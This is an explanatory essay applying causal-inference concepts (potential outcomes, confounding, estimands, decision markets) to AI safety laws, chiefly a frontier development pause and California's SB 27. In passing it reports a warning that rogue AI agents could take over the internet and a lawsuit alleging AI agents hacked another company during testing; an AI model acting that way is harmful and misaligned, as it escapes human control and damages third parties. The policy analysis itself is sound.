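# Estimating the causal effects of AI safety laws, with a development pause as the main case

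## What is the causal effect of an AI safety law?

The causal effect of a law is the difference between what happens if a legislature passes it and what would happen otherwise. For AI safety laws, the outcomes range from ordinary harms, such as fraud and security breaches, to a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI systems. The most far-reaching of these laws would impose a pause, a period in which developers stop work to increase the capabilities of frontier AI (the most advanced systems at the time). Legislators voting on a pause will hear both that it would make the world safer and that it would make the world more dangerous. Neither claim means much unless we know what the pause is being compared with.

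To estimate the effect of a pause, we should compare it with the status quo path, which is how laws, company conduct and AI capabilities would develop without the pause. The present is the wrong comparison because conditions will change even if the bill fails. Companies will go on training models, some will change their safety practices, and other laws may pass. A pause could therefore lower risk even if risk rises in the years after it, provided risk would have risen further on the status quo path.

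The question became pressing in autumn 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development. It also cites critics' warnings that intervention would mainly protect incumbent firms. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar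 unveiled a separate bill that includes a pause.

### Two potential outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe the comparison using potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to non-experimental data in 1974 (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025, *Causal Inference*). The treatment is the policy option whose effect someone wants to know. A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a patient, a company, a country or, for a worldwide pause, the whole world. Each unit has one potential outcome for every option, which is what would happen under that option, whether or not anyone chooses it.

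Let Y be 1 if an AI catastrophe occurs within ten years of the vote and 0 otherwise. Y(pause) is the value of Y if the pause passes, and Y(status quo) is its value if the pause fails. The effect of the pause on this world is Y(pause) − Y(status quo). Since each of these two values can be 0 or 1, the legislator could be in any of four kinds of world.

| Kind of world | Y(pause) | Y(status quo) | Effect of the pause |
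|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The pause prevents a catastrophe | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| The pause brings one about | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Catastrophe either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Much of the public argument concerns one potential outcome at a time. Amodei warned that rogue AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months, which is a claim about Y(status quo). David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, countered that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, which is a claim about Y(pause). Both could be right, and the effect of a pause depends on both outcomes.

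We can observe only one of the two columns, pause or no pause. If the pause passes and ten quiet years follow, the world could be in either the first row or the second, and no record of those years can show which. Supporters will say that the pause worked, and opponents will say that it was a waste. The statistician Paul Holland called this inability to observe both outcomes the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes it with a table that has one row per unit and one column per option, where an observer sees only half the entries.

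Researchers therefore usually estimate the average causal effect instead of the effect for a single unit. This is the mean of Y(pause) − Y(status quo) across many units. With only one world, the average must be taken over the ways the world might be, given what people know on the day of the vote. It then equals the probability of catastrophe if the pause is imposed minus the probability on the status quo path, which is also the probability of the table's third row minus that of its second. So a pause that rarely changes the outcome can have the same average effect as one that often prevents a catastrophe and almost as often causes one. Even with a perfect experiment, researchers could not distinguish these two cases, because they would never observe both columns for the same unit.

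The average effect is one example of an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A complete estimand specifies the outcome, the population, the period, and the two options being compared. If any of these is left out, people may disagree without realizing they mean different quantities. For example, some American states have passed a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. The law's average effect across all states is one estimand. Its effect in the states that chose to pass it, which statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated, is another, and could well be larger if those states had more AI companies to regulate. A study of the states with the law estimates the second quantity, but a legislator in a state without it needs to know the effect it would have there.

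The effect of a choice also depends on whether we assess it before or after the outcome is known. Wang and colleagues borrow an example in which someone offers a player $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. The player calls heads and loses. Before the flip, calling heads instead of tails made no difference to the expected winnings. Given that the coin came up tails, however, calling tails would have won $10,000. A commission of inquiry after an AI disaster would ask what a different choice would have changed, given everything that then happened. A legislator has to vote before the outcome is known, so they need to estimate the law's expected effect, which generally requires weaker assumptions.

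### Why one world is harder than a drug trial

A drug trial can't show what the drug did for any one patient, because each patient's outcome is observed either with the drug or without it. But when there are many patients, the average outcome among those who took the drug can stand in for what would have happened to the rest if they had taken it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) treats the need for multiple units as a basic feature of the approach, since a single unit shows at most one of its outcomes. According to *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018), the difficulty would disappear if units were identical, or if a unit returned exactly to its initial state some time after treatment. An engineer can sometimes arrange the latter by testing a machine, resetting it and testing it again.

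Researchers cannot compare a world that paused AI development with an otherwise identical world that did not, or rerun the same years without the pause. Comparing countries or companies provides more units, which may be enough for local outcomes, such as how often companies report safety incidents. It does not help with the outcome that most concerns advocates of a pause, a global catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would strike every country, whether or not it had paused, so a comparison between countries would show no difference even if the pause had greatly changed the odds.

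### Seeing a law and imposing it

Even with many units, comparing places that have an AI law with places that do not can give a misleading estimate of the law's effect, because legislatures do not adopt laws at random. A confounder is something that affects both whether a law is adopted and the outcome the law is meant to change. Rapid progress in AI, for example, may both push legislators to pass a safety law and increase the number of incidents, so that places with the law record more harm even if the law prevents some. The events of September 2026 fit this pattern. The industry's agreement on slowing down came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). If a warning like that reflects real danger, that danger also makes a law more likely.

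In a simple model, let L stand for background conditions, such as how dangerous current systems are. Whether the law passes depends on L and on political chance. The outcome depends on L, the law and separate chance factors. Someone who sees that the law has passed learns that it is in force and that L probably had a value that makes passage more likely. Imposing the law, by contrast, means replacing the rule by which L influences the legislature with "the law passes" and leaving everything else unchanged, so L keeps the distribution it had before.

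The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish observing a pause from imposing one. E[Y | pause] is the average outcome among cases where a pause passed, and E[Y | do(pause)] is the average outcome if someone imposed the pause. The two generally differ when there is a confounder, and only the second is used to calculate a causal effect. For the same reason, a forecast of risk given that a law passes is different from a forecast of what the law would do, even if the forecast comes from a betting market.

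Randomisation removes confounding. If a coin toss determines which patients receive a drug, their prior health doesn't affect who gets it, and the two groups differ on average only in the drug. This holds for every confounder, including those nobody has thought of. *Challenges in Statistics* (Cinelli, Feller and colleagues, 2025) traces the method from agricultural trials in the 1920s and 1930s to the US Food and Drug Administration's insistence on randomised experiments for new drugs, and reports that large technology companies now run hundreds of thousands of experiments a year on their own products. Laws are not normally assigned at random, so this method is rarely available for estimating their effects.

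Without a coin, an analyst can try to adjust. The procedure is to sort cases by L, compare those with and without the law inside each group, and then average the differences, weighting each group by its share of all cases:

average effect = average over L of { E[Y | law, L] − E[Y | no law, L] }

The raw comparison averages outcomes with the law over the kinds of places that adopt such laws, and outcomes without it over the kinds that do not, so part of the difference in outcomes comes from differences between the places. The adjusted formula uses the same mix of places for both averages. But if the confounder is how dangerous current systems are, and nobody can measure that, we cannot group places by it to make the adjustment.

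### What has to be true for the answer to be causal

Identification means showing that a causal effect can be computed from observable data under stated assumptions. For example, if two similar states differ in their AI incident rates only because a procedural accident delayed a law in one of them, the difference between their rates identifies the law's effect in those states. More data cannot make up for a failure of identification, because a larger sample makes a confounded estimate more precise without removing its bias.

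The first standard assumption is that the treatment is well defined, which means it is specified closely enough that two people would implement the same thing. The usual textbook counterexample is the effect of obesity on heart disease. People can lose weight through diet, surgery or illness, with different consequences for the heart, so "not being obese" does not describe one treatment. "Slowing down AI" is also too vague. The Sanders–Casar bill would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had set safety rules, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), whereas Amodei has suggested, among other things, a "speed limit" on models that can improve themselves. A legislator considering one of these policies could learn little from an estimate of the other's effect.

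The next assumption is that there are no spillovers, meaning that one jurisdiction's or company's treatment does not affect the outcomes of others. For example, if a pause in the United States led Chinese developers to take the lead, it would change the risk in countries that had passed no law. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over those of authoritarian states. With spillovers, two potential outcomes per unit are too few. If there are two countries, and each either pauses or does not, each country has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of choices. With N countries, each has 2 to the power N.

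Cinelli and colleagues observe that spillovers are often the norm in social settings. They describe the usual remedy as assuming that other units' treatments matter only through some simple summary, such as the fraction of a pupil's classmates who receive tutoring. For AI laws, a natural summary would be the share of the world's frontier developers that a law covers. That may be too simple, since one uncovered developer close to the frontier could matter more than ten far behind it. Randomising which countries pause would not solve the problem either, because their rivals could still react.

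Last, the cases under each option must be comparable. Once the analyst has adjusted for the measured variables, no other factor may influence both the adoption of the law and the outcome. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of falling under either option, which statisticians call positivity. This condition may roughly hold for modest rules such as reporting requirements, which some jurisdictions have and others do not. No country has yet stopped frontier development by law, so the data contain no cases of a full pause.

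Data cannot confirm these assumptions, so judging them takes knowledge of the subject. Cinelli and colleagues point to research on whether the death penalty deters murder, where estimates often relied on strong and arguably implausible assumptions. Another assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that imposing the law leaves the rest of the system working as before. A law that requires companies to report incidents may increase the number recorded while the true number falls. Anyone who counts reports would then wrongly conclude that the law increased incidents.

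### Measuring, predicting and deciding

People mean different things when they ask what a law does, and the easiest of these to estimate is the effect of a law already in force. The analyst has a record of what happened with the law, and tries to estimate what would have happened without it from other places or earlier years.

Predicting the effect of a law that nobody has passed is harder, because on the day of the vote both potential outcomes are still in the future. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth, 2026) shows how difficult such predictions can be even with good data. The paper studies bail judges in New York City. Courts assign these judges to cases more or less at random, and the judges differ in how many defendants they release before trial. The data yielded a useful range of answers about releasing everyone. The additional defendants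 released would commit more pretrial misconduct than those judges release now.

If a quota required the strictest 90 per cent of judges to match the release rate of the most lenient 10 per cent, however, the data alone placed no limit on misconduct among the additional defendants released. The judges might fill the quota with people whom no judge had ever released, and the records don't show how such people would behave if released. The range narrowed only after the researchers added an assumption about how often judges disagree, which they based on panels of judges ruling on the same cases.

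The bail study's method also requires that the policy affect outcomes only by changing who is released, which rules out wider reactions such as weaker deterrence. A pause meets both requirements less well, because it would put companies in a position that nobody has observed, and much of its effect would come through the reactions of rivals, investors and other governments. Predictions about a pause therefore have to rely more on theory and judgement than the bail study did.

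Deciding whether to pass a law is a separate task from estimating its effect. In statistics, research on policy learning looks for the rule that produces the best average outcome, which in the simplest case means treating exactly those groups whom the treatment helps on average. A legislator has a single vote to cast about a single world, and has to weigh any reduction in risk against downsides such as delayed medicines or a lost lead over a rival. If every plausible size of the effect favours the same vote, the legislator doesn't need to know which size is right. But the legislator also has to judge how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which no estimate of the effect can settle. Putting off a pause until a better estimate is available also means continuing on the status quo path in the meantime.

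## What exactly is being compared when a pause is set against the status quo?

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced several quite different bills to slow AI development. SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on two of the other bills. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let development continue but limit the share of computing power, or compute, that the largest developers could use for it. This makes it a pacing rule, which is any rule that slows frontier development without necessarily stopping it. Even two outright pauses can have quite different effects.

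### What a pause has to specify

A bill has to say who must stop. It might cover every developer in the world, every developer in one country, or only those above some size. A size threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but developers just below it can catch up with those above it, or do research for them.

Anyone comparing a pause with the status quo has to specify which activities stop. Developers train new models, use existing ones for internal research, and sell access to them. If a law stopped only training, researchers could spend the pause using today's models to find better training methods to use once it ended. If it stopped only new releases, capabilities could keep growing inside the companies. Much of the current worry is about internal use, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same.

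The chips used for capability research will still be available during a pause, so the law should specify what they may be used for. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model, from state hazard, the danger that accrues every month existing models are in use. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. If developers use all the freed compute to serve customers, the world gets extra months of state hazard and little new protection. If they use it for safety research, the results may make every later model less dangerous.

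The effect of a pause depends on its length and its trigger. A pause can start on a fixed date, when a regulator makes a finding, or when a model reaches some level of capability. If only a disaster can trigger it, its effect is the effect of pausing in a world that has just had a disaster.

Finally, proposals differ in what would end the pause. The Sanders–Casar bill would end it once a new federal department had set safety rules. Other proposals would end it on a set date, or when developers can show that their next models are safe. The length is known in advance if the date is set, but under a safety test it depends on how fast researchers make progress and who judges the models' safety, so anyone forecasting the pause's effect must also forecast its length.

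### Six pacing rules

Gan sets out six rules for a developer that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research.

| Rule | What it requires | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research; capability research gets the rest | How the developer classifies its compute; the safety research it publishes |
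| Pause, all compute to customers | No capability research and no safety research | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | No dedicated capability research; the freed compute goes to safety research | That capability research has stopped, and that safety compute really does safety research |
| Lag on research models | Capability researchers may use only the model of some months earlier | Which model the researchers use |
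| Safety floor | More compute for safety research, taken from customers; capability research continues unchanged | How the developer classifies its compute; the safety research it publishes |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly hazard of catastrophe stays below a cap; a developer at the cap slows down and moves the freed compute to safety research | The hazard itself, as third parties assess it |

Four of these six come from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. Gan adds the other two, the pause with safety research and the safety floor. Two of the six are pauses in the strict sense, and they differ in whether safety research continues, so a legislator who votes for "a pause on AI research" could be voting for either.

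The numbers in a rule can matter as much as its type. The AI Futures Project's example of compute floors reserves at least 70 per cent of compute for customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capability research. Gan's scenario assumes that an unregulated developer spends half its compute on capability research, so these floors would cut that compute tenfold. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in one of Gan's examples, capability research would run at about a third of its former speed, which is close to a pause. Floors of 40 and 10 per cent would not affect the same developer's capability research, only how it splits the other half of its compute between customers and safety research.

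The last column shows how far enforcement relies on judgement. Which model researchers use is a question of fact, although the developer holds the records. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since an experiment that finds a model's weaknesses can also help make the model more capable. A risk ceiling directly limits what legislators care about, but no instrument measures the monthly chance of catastrophe, so the assessors' opinion becomes part of the treatment.

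### SB 27 as a real text

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, and Attorney General Rob Bonta is one of its sponsors. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so the weaknesses they list are more credible than their praise.

From 1 April 2027, the bill would impose two limits on "very large frontier developers". These have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and have trained a model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

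- The compute cap would limit the share of their compute that goes to frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents.
- The deployment lag would apply for a set period after a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) last changed. During that time the developer could train the model, evaluate it, serve it to customers or run it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

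SB 27 leaves blank both the percentage for the cap and the length of the lag, so it has no single effect to estimate until someone fills them in. If a developer now spends half its compute on research, a cap of 60 per cent would do nothing and a cap of 5 per cent would be drastic.

From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make regulatory findings and review less burdensome options. Forecasting the bill's effect therefore includes forecasting what the office would decide.

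Lifland and colleagues' main concern is that models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations are exempt. Training methods improve quickly, so a new model below the threshold may outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. Developers could then do their research with small models and lose little. Start-ups could also do the research for them using the developers' newest models, with no lag and without it counting towards the cap. Each developer may choose how to measure its compute, and independent verification starts only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap does.

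Because of these gaps, the effect of passing SB 27 may be much smaller than the effect of cutting research to the capped share. Drug trials have the same problem when some patients don't take their pills. Statisticians call the effect of assigning a treatment, whether or not patients take it, the intention-to-treat effect. Legislators need the equivalent estimate for SB 27 because they are deciding whether to pass the law, which doesn't guarantee compliance.

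Timing is part of the treatment too. Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. But one of them puts the median date for AI that fully automates AI research at May 2027, a month after the cap would begin, and the others put it later that year. If they are right, starting the cap six months late could remove much of the benefit. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and thinks it could seriously slow capabilities, but he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation.

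### A waiting period or a full stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing capability gains so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. Its reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

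In the November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggests making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen this period.

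Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but finds it too short. Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Under those assumptions, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar figure for superintelligence. They explain that the delay is short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

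The larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

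That proposal is a plan with branches, which statisticians call a dynamic treatment regime. Its effect depends on how likely the talks are to succeed and on what happens in each case. Estimating the effect of a one-year pause followed by business as usual would not give the effect of Lifland's plan, even though the first year might look identical.

### What happens if the bill fails

The status quo already includes a good deal of regulation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its effect will depend partly on implementation choices the state is still making, which Ziosi (2026) examines in *Trust but Verify*. The attorney general's office monitors compliance (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*) and has separately sued OpenAI over claims that poor security during testing let its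 AI agents hack another company. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

More rules are likely whether or not a pause passes. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, though most had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. In 2026 California's governor signed bills on independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (Focal News, 2026) reports that California's new legislative session opened with more than a dozen AI bills, and that both the outgoing governor and the governor-elect support new rules. One of these bills, AB 1, would strengthen SB 53 and put evaluators inside AI companies.

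Regulation could also loosen. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. If the bill passed, the path without SB 27 might have stronger federal controls and weaker state ones.

Companies may slow down without a law, and the status quo should include any such delay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and is delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that the training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, while Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days wholly inadequate and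 argues that developers need to stop altogether. But even small steps can reduce the delay that a law would add. Gould and Bostock estimate a delay of 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 days from a 14-day wait, so if the leading developers would have waited 14 days anyway, a law requiring 60 would add only 89 days.

Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* reports forecasts that Macroscopic Ventures commissioned from a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation. The panel forecast how long deliberate pacing of any kind, voluntary or compulsory, would delay "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gave a 19 per cent chance of a delay of a year or more. The pooled forecast implies a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight.

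Suppose a law guaranteed a total delay of 12 months by topping up whatever slowing would have happened without it. It would add 12 months compared with a world that has no pacing at all, but less on average compared with the panel's forecast. In the 19 per cent of forecast cases that already had a year's delay, it would add nothing. In roughly another 31 per cent, the delay would already be between 4 and 12 months, so the law would add at most 8. Averaged over all cases, it would add between 4 months (12 minus the mean forecast delay of 8) and about 8.5 months.

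This calculation probably understates the law's contribution, because the panel's forecast includes the chance that this law passes, which the status quo path should leave out. The contrast also would not shrink if the law's 12 months came on top of other slowing. The panel was divided, with four forecasters putting the chance of at least a month's delay from US government-mandated pacing at 25 to 30 per cent and four putting it at 55 to 70 per cent. The panel thought states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing but less able to cause major delays, which matters for forecasting the effect of SB 27.

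### How a pause would affect outcomes

A causal diagram shows what affects what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For a pause, the main paths are these:

- Pause → less capability research → dangerous capabilities arrive later.
- Pause → more time, and perhaps more compute, for safety research → less hazard from each later model.
- Pause → existing models stay at the frontier for longer → more months of state hazard at that level.
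- Pause → rivals outside the law catch up → a different developer may reach dangerous capabilities first.
- Pause → new medicines and other benefits arrive later → some people go without them.
- Pause → a change in who holds power over AI.
- End of the pause → research resumes with more chips and new ideas → faster progress than before.

The danger of current systems, a confounder, has arrows both to the pause and to the outcomes.

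Some of these paths lower the risk of catastrophe and others raise it. Power could become more or less concentrated. Critics expect regulation to protect the leading companies, whereas Mowshowitz points out that the California bills would meaningfully restrict only frontier developers. An outright pause might let smaller companies catch up, or give great influence to the officials who decide when it ends.

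People often overlook what happens when a pause ends. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year. If a developer paused for a year while its stock of chips kept growing, it could then return to its original rate of progress with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If it went back to using half for research, it would have four times the research compute it had when the pause began. Under the square-root rule, it would then progress twice as fast and make up part of the delay. Whether a law limits research after the pause is therefore as important to specify as the length of the pause.

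The total effect of a pause combines all these paths, so an analyst estimating it should not adjust for variables on them. For example, comparing paused and unpaused places with equally capable models would hide any benefit of having less capable models.

### Which outcomes can anyone observe?

A study of a pause could measure many outcomes. The easiest ones to observe tend to be furthest from catastrophe.

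| Outcome | What observers could learn under the option chosen |
|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on capability research | Observable if developers report it and someone checks |
| Date when AI reaches a capability milestone | Observable if people agree on a test beforehand, though companies may keep their best models secret |
| Reported safety incidents | Observable, but a law can change how many incidents companies report |
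| Incidents that cause mass casualties or very large losses | Mostly observable, but probably too rare for a few years of data to show a trend |
| Progress in safety research | Papers and test results are observable; the resulting fall in hazard is not |
| Rivals' progress | Partly observable from the models they release |
| Delayed benefits | Actual discoveries are observable; those that would have come sooner are not |
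| Concentration of power | Market shares are observable; political influence is harder to measure |
| Irreversible loss of human control | Probably observable if it happens, but its probability is not |

SB 53 provides a threshold for mass casualties or very large losses. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model doing something on the bill's list, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Analysts who use this threshold should mostly agree on which incidents count.

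Observable outcomes can mislead when they are used as proxies for catastrophe. Under SB 27, for example, the reported share of compute going to research might fall sharply while developers moved their research to small models that the law exempts. The law would then look effective even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without it.

### One complete comparison

Here is a version of the question that leaves much less room for misunderstanding:

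- Treatment: on 1 March 2027 Congress passes a 12-month pause that starts on 1 April. It covers every developer operating in the United States that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year. These developers may not do capability research, including with small models or through contractors. They may keep serving existing models to customers, and must move the freed compute to safety research. The pause ends on 31 March 2028, with no limit on research afterwards.
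- Comparison: Congress rejects the bill on 1 March 2027. Other laws, company policies and voluntary slowing then develop as they would, and a later vote may still bring in a pause.
- Outcome: whether humans irreversibly lose control of AI, anywhere in the world, by 1 March 2037.
- Estimand: the probability of that outcome if someone imposed passage, minus its probability if someone imposed rejection, given what people know just before the vote.

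## Why can a forecast of risk under a law differ from the law's effect?

To estimate that difference, Congress could ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if the pause passes and how likely it is if the pause fails. The answers would be conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome given that a law is adopted, or given that it is not. But Congress needs causal forecasts, which give the probabilities if someone imposed each option without changing anything before the vote. Even perfectly accurate conditional forecasts can make a law that reduces risk appear to increase it.

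### How a decision market works

A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each option, whose prices inform or determine the decision. For a pause, it would work like this:

1. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays $1 if a catastrophe occurs by 2037. Bets in one market count only if the pause passes, and bets in the other count only if it fails.
2. People trade. Someone who puts the risk under a pause at 12 per cent will buy contracts in the first market at 10 cents and sell them at 15.
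3. Legislators compare the two prices and vote.
4. The exchange cancels all trades in the market for the option that lost, and refunds the money. Contracts in the other market pay out according to what happens.

Because of the refund, the price is a conditional probability. A buyer who pays x for a contract in the first market has an expected profit of

P(pause passes) × [P(catastrophe given that the pause passes) − x]

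This is zero when x equals the conditional probability, however likely the pause is to pass. Traders therefore need no opinion about how Congress will vote. (A real contract would have to pay out on something milder than human extinction, since nobody could collect afterwards.)

Without refundable bets, an analyst has to infer the conditional probabilities from other prices. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) does this for an election in Maine. After a new scandal, the market probability that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary rose from 9 to 96 per cent, and the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54 to 63 per cent. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise suggests that the party's chance of winning would be about 10 points higher without Platner, if the scandal had no other effect on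 it. The post argues that refundable bets would have given decision makers what they need, a cleaner estimate before the scandal broke.

The economist Robin Hanson described decision markets in 1999 and then proposed futarchy, a form of government based on them. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (Hanson 2007, first drafted in 2000) proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and that a proposal become law when market prices clearly imply that it would raise expected welfare. Hanson's case depends on the assumptions that democracies fail mainly by not using available information, that speculative markets are the best institutions known for gathering it, and that people can tell afterwards whether a nation has done well.

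To support the second assumption, Hanson cites evidence that betting markets beat national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons for US presidential elections, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of printer sales six times out of eight. This is good evidence that markets can predict events. But voters don't use the market's odds to choose a president, so we can learn little from it about whether prices in a decision market measure the effects of a decision.

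### An accurate forecast that points the wrong way

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in the coming months. A pause passes with probability 0.8 after an incident and 0.1 otherwise. After an incident, the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent without a pause and 20 per cent with one. If there is no incident, it is 5 per cent without a pause and 3 per cent with one. These numbers are invented, but in both situations the pause helps. Here is what they imply for 10,000 possible worlds:

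| Situation | Worlds | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, pause passes | 1,600 | 20% | 320 |
| Incident, pause fails | 400 | 30% | 120 |
| No incident, pause passes | 800 | 3% | 24 |
| No incident, pause fails | 7,200 | 5% | 360 |

The pause passes in 2,400 worlds, and a catastrophe happens in 344 of them, so an accurate forecast of the risk given a pause is 14.3 per cent. It fails in 7,600 worlds, and a catastrophe happens in 480 of them, so the forecast given no pause is 6.3 per cent. A legislator who compared these numbers would conclude that a pause more than doubles the risk.

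Suppose someone imposes the pause in all 10,000 worlds. An incident still happens in 2,000 of them, and 20 per cent of those, or 400, end in catastrophe. Of the other 8,000 worlds, 3 per cent, or 240, end in catastrophe. The total risk is therefore 6.4 per cent. If someone instead blocks the pause in every world, 600 worlds with an incident and 400 without one end in catastrophe, so the risk is 10.0 per cent. Imposing the pause cuts the risk by more than a third.

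The incident is a confounder. It happened in two thirds of the worlds where the pause passed, but in only about 5 per cent of those where it failed. Without the pause, the worlds that adopted it would have had a risk of 21.7 per cent, about 15 points higher than the risk in the others. The pause lowered their risk by about 7 points, but it was still about 8 points higher than in the others.

Traders in the pause market are right to value the contract at 14.3 cents. Anyone who sold it at 6.4 cents, the price that matches the true risk under an imposed pause, would lose money on average. A panel of experts' forecast would also differ from the pause's effect if they took "if the pause passes" literally. The Maine contracts would have had the same problem. Before the scandal, bets on the Democrats winning if Platner stayed would mostly have counted in cases where no scandal broke, so their price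 would have reflected the absence of a scandal as well as the effect of Platner staying.

Forecasts conditional on different decisions can differ even when the decision has no effect on the outcome. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), the blogger Anders_H imagines a market on whether North Korea will attack the United States with nuclear weapons, conditional on who wins the 2016 election. The example has seven equally likely states of the world. Two of them lead to an attack regardless of who is president, so the risk is 2/7 under either candidate. But the election result is correlated with a coup that would prevent an attack. An attack occurs in one of the three states in which Hillary Clinton wins and one of the four in which Jeb Bush wins, so accurate prices imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush.

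The bias could also make a pause look more effective than it is. If companies stopped lobbying against a pause only after they had made their systems safer, pauses would tend to become law in safer worlds, and the conditional forecasts would overstate the benefit. A legislator who doesn't know why a pause would pass can't tell whether to adjust the prices up or down.

### Dynomight's coins

In Hanson's original proposal, market prices determine the decision, so incidents could affect the decision only by changing the prices. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) that basing the decision on prices does not solve the problem.

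In one of Dynomight's examples, a bettor thinks a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20 per cent or a 60 per cent chance of landing heads. If someone is certain to flip the coin, a contract that pays $1 on heads is worth 40 cents. But suppose the seller first measures the coin with a laser and refunds the money unless heads is more likely than tails. The bettor can now pay up to 60 cents, because the bet counts only if the coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads.

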